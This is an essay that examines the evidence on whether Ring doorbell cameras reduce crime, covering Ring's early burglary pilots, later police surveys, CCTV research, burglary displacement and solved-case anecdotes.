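Ring's cameras seem to cluster in richer areas, at least in Los Angeles, which complicates this argument. In Washington, gentrifying neighbourhoods embraced the city's camera subsidies while take-up elsewhere was uneven, according to DCist's *D.C. Pays Residents To Install Home Security Cameras*. The people doorbells record most often may therefore be fairly affluent residents walking past their neighbours' houses. *Surveilling Surveillance*, however, found that other outdoor cameras were concentrated in neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to minorities.

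But being filmed does very little harm to a resident whom everyone on the street recognises. A stranger whom residents find suspicious may face a confrontation, as the man with the sleeping bag did, or a visit from the police. Gilliard's argument is stronger as a claim about these consequences than as one about the number of recordings. Even then the evidence is incomplete, because nobody has studied how many of the people in Neighbors videos were later stopped or arrested by police.

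The app can also frighten its users. Arzu told The Markup that his wife became obsessed with crime reports on Neighbors and the family moved out of South Los Angeles because she felt unsafe. Her fear had a basis, since crime there was well above the city's average, although Arzu called it "just a little quiet neighborhood".

### Ring's early claims about burglary

The EFF titled its post *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer in Ring's Surveillance Nightmare*. Taken literally, the title would be false if a Ring camera had protected even one person. A fairer reading is that the network doesn't make neighbourhoods safer, which is the opposite of what Ring promises. Siminoff has predicted that cameras with AI could come close to eliminating crime in an ordinary neighbourhood in 12 to 24 months, "maybe even within a year", according to Pixel Envy's *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article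 About Amazon’s Ring*.

Ring's original evidence was a 2015 pilot in Wilshire Park, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, where it gave away about 40 doorbells, enough for roughly a tenth of the homes. LAPD captain Vito Palazzolo told a local television station that burglaries there had fallen by about 55% (Security Sales & Integration, *Video Doorbells Help Thwart Burglaries in Los Angeles Neighborhood*). Siminoff concluded that a doorbell also protects the houses around it. More than a dozen small cities then agreed to subsidise Ring doorbells for their residents, under contracts worth at least $420,000.

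MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) checked Ring's pilots against public crime data and an independent test in Utah.

| Place | Original result | What the reporters found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wilshire Park, 2015–16 | Ring: burglaries down 55% compared with nearby areas | The LAPD's own later analysis put the fall at 21%, or 42% compared with nearby areas; public data for the three districts containing the doorbells show a rise |
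| Newark, New Jersey, 2018 | Ring: home burglaries down more than 50% from April to July | Burglaries fell by up to 65% in other parts of the city |
| West Valley City, Utah, 2017–18 | City: burglaries down 41% in the area with doorbells | They fell by 50% in the neighbouring area that received none |

The small number of burglaries in Wilshire Park makes percentage changes unreliable. If a neighbourhood had, hypothetically, 11 burglaries one year and five the next, that would be a 55% fall, but one gang moving elsewhere could account for all of it. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, said the sample was too small to separate an effect from random variation. The improvement also didn't last, and in 2017 Wilshire Park had more burglaries than in any of the previous seven years.

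Ring may also have published only its best results. A residents' association in nearby Country Club Park told the reporters that Ring had run a parallel study there with 200 devices. Ring never reported any results from it, and public data show that burglaries in the area rose for three years in a row.

The Utah test was the best of the three because it had a comparison group. The city gave doorbells to about a tenth of the households in an area of 764 homes and none to an area of 754 homes with similar crime levels. But the test was small, the two areas were next to each other, and Ring offered discounts in both, so some homes in the comparison area may have had doorbells too. The result is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't show that doorbells attract burglars.

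### What police and researchers have found since

In early 2020, Farivar of NBC News interviewed 40 police agencies in eight states, all of which had been Ring partners for at least three months. Thirteen had made no arrests as a result of Ring footage, 13 confirmed some, two gave estimates, and the rest didn't know. None collected data on whether the partnership had reduced crime.

Police in Winter Park, Florida, whose chief had appeared in a promotional video for Ring, had made no arrests using Ring footage in nearly two years. The cameras had identified one would-be thief, a 13-year-old boy who opened two parcels, decided he didn't like the contents and cycled away. Houston police estimated that Ring footage had helped them make more than 100 arrests in over a year, while the city had about 16,000 burglaries annually. Lieutenant Jack Harvey of the Houston police called Ring "an incremental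 change". His department already had more evidence that could solve crimes than its investigators could handle, so extra video did little to help.

Farivar's survey covered only 40 of the 17,985 police agencies in the United States, a total given in Engadget's *Ring footage might not be very useful for catching criminals* (2020), and the 40 were not a random sample. Most had been partners for less than two years. Departments that don't track Ring footage also can't know whether the footage was useful or useless.

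CNET compared thefts in three of Ring's earliest partner cities during the 12 months before and after each partnership began. It found minimal impact, according to Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime* (2020). Like Ring's Newark study, the comparison had no control group, and signing an agreement with police doesn't by itself add cameras to houses.

Scientific American cites Calacci and colleagues as evidence that the cameras may have little or no impact on crime in Los Angeles, but their study doesn't really test this. They found no significant correlation between how much people in an area posted on Neighbors and the area's official rates of theft, burglary and similar crimes in 2019. That suggests the app gives users a distorted picture of local crime. To measure the cameras' effect on crime, researchers would need to compare crime rates before and after the cameras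 were installed, rather than count posts.

No controlled study of Ring doorbells seems to have followed the one in Utah. Research on other cameras is more rigorous, though it transfers imperfectly:

- A review of 40 years of research on closed-circuit television found that systems with someone actively monitoring them significantly reduced crime, while passive ones did not, according to Scientific American. Most doorbells fall somewhere in between, because an owner gets an alert but often doesn't look. Ring's "virtual security guard" service, in which a live operator responds to alerts, is closer to the kind that worked.
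- Wheeler, in *CCTV and clearance rates paper published*, reports that nearby cameras raised the chance of police solving a case by about two percentage points, for example from 10% to 12%. The gain was mostly in thefts and disappeared within 1,000 feet.
- A study of licence plate readers that its authors describe in City Journal found that vehicle thefts fell by about 11% in the first year, compared with agencies that had no readers. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that the readers caused the drop.

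The plate readers had an advantage over doorbells because they detect wanted cars and alert the police directly, whereas a doorbell usually gives police a picture of somebody they can't name. Ring gave up its deal with Flock, whose main product, plate readers, has better evidence behind it than Ring's doorbells do.

### Burglars who go next door

In a survey of burglars cited by Consumers' Checkbook, about half said they would abandon a break-in if they noticed a camera or security system. Police in Cape Coral, Florida, told NBC News that people they had arrested for burglary checked for Ring cameras first. Burglaries in the city fell from 202 in the first half of 2018 to 147 in the first half of 2019, after its police joined Ring's network. But they had already fallen by half over the previous ten years without it.

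A camera can protect its owner without making the street any safer if the burglar picks another house. Chelsea Binns, a professor at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, told WBUR that hers was the only home on her block to escape a series of burglaries. She credits her cameras and the lawn signs advertising them. Her account is a good reason for one household to buy a camera, but it doesn't show whether cameras reduce total crime, because the burglars may have chosen her neighbours' homes instead.

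Burglars must notice a camera before it can deter them. Read Hayes, a criminologist who studies parcel theft for a retail industry group, told NBC News that Ring's doorbell was too discreet to be a strong deterrent. He thought the best protection was to leave parcels out of sight of the road. A conspicuous sign may therefore cause some of the deterrence that owners credit to the camera.

### What solved cases can show

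Police have had some successes with residents' footage. A newsletter from the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing, describes a detective in Westminster, Colorado, who arrested two suspects and recovered stolen weapons after asking residents for footage. In Marietta, doorbell video helped police solve two missing child cases. The newsletter describes its evidence of lower crime as anecdotal. Ring's favourite example, the Brown University shooting, is weaker than the company made it sound.

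Such cases prove that footage can help, sometimes when it matters most, but they can't show how often it helps, because newsletters don't report on videos that led nowhere. After two women were shot in Akron, Ohio, in June 2023, police had Ring footage of the attack but had made no arrests when Scientific American reported on it months later. By then the city had given away nearly all of 460 Ring doorbells, and its detectives could not name a case in which the doorbells had directly helped.

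Siminoff's argument from the Nancy Guthrie case has the opposite problem, because no result could prove it wrong. In March 2026, while the case was still unsolved, he said police might already have solved it if more people had cameras on their homes (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras*). Anyone can say the same about any unsolved crime.

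Washington, D.C., has the most useful records because it must report every year on the cameras it subsidises, which include many brands. The Office of Victim Services and Justice Grants' report for the year to September 2024 lists 15 documented police requests for footage and six arrests to which video contributed, four of them in murder cases. The following year there were 11 documented requests and no such arrests. Both years' figures are probably too low because detectives sometimes contact owners without recording it. The city also cannot count crimes that the cameras deterred.

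Six arrests in two years is very few for nearly 30,000 cameras. But an arrest for murder may well make someone safer, so the EFF's "no one" goes too far, at least for home cameras in general. The EFF could safely have written that Ring has never shown that its cameras make neighbourhoods safer.

Ring could settle much of this. Cuellar told MIT Technology Review that a proper study would cover dozens of districts far apart, use many more doorbells than in Wilshire Park, run for longer, and choose at random which homes receive them. Ring has given away enough cameras to run such a study. Amazon also knows how often it replaces parcels that customers say never arrived, which would help show whether thefts fall as doorbells spread. NBC News asked for that number in 2020, and Amazon declined to share it.
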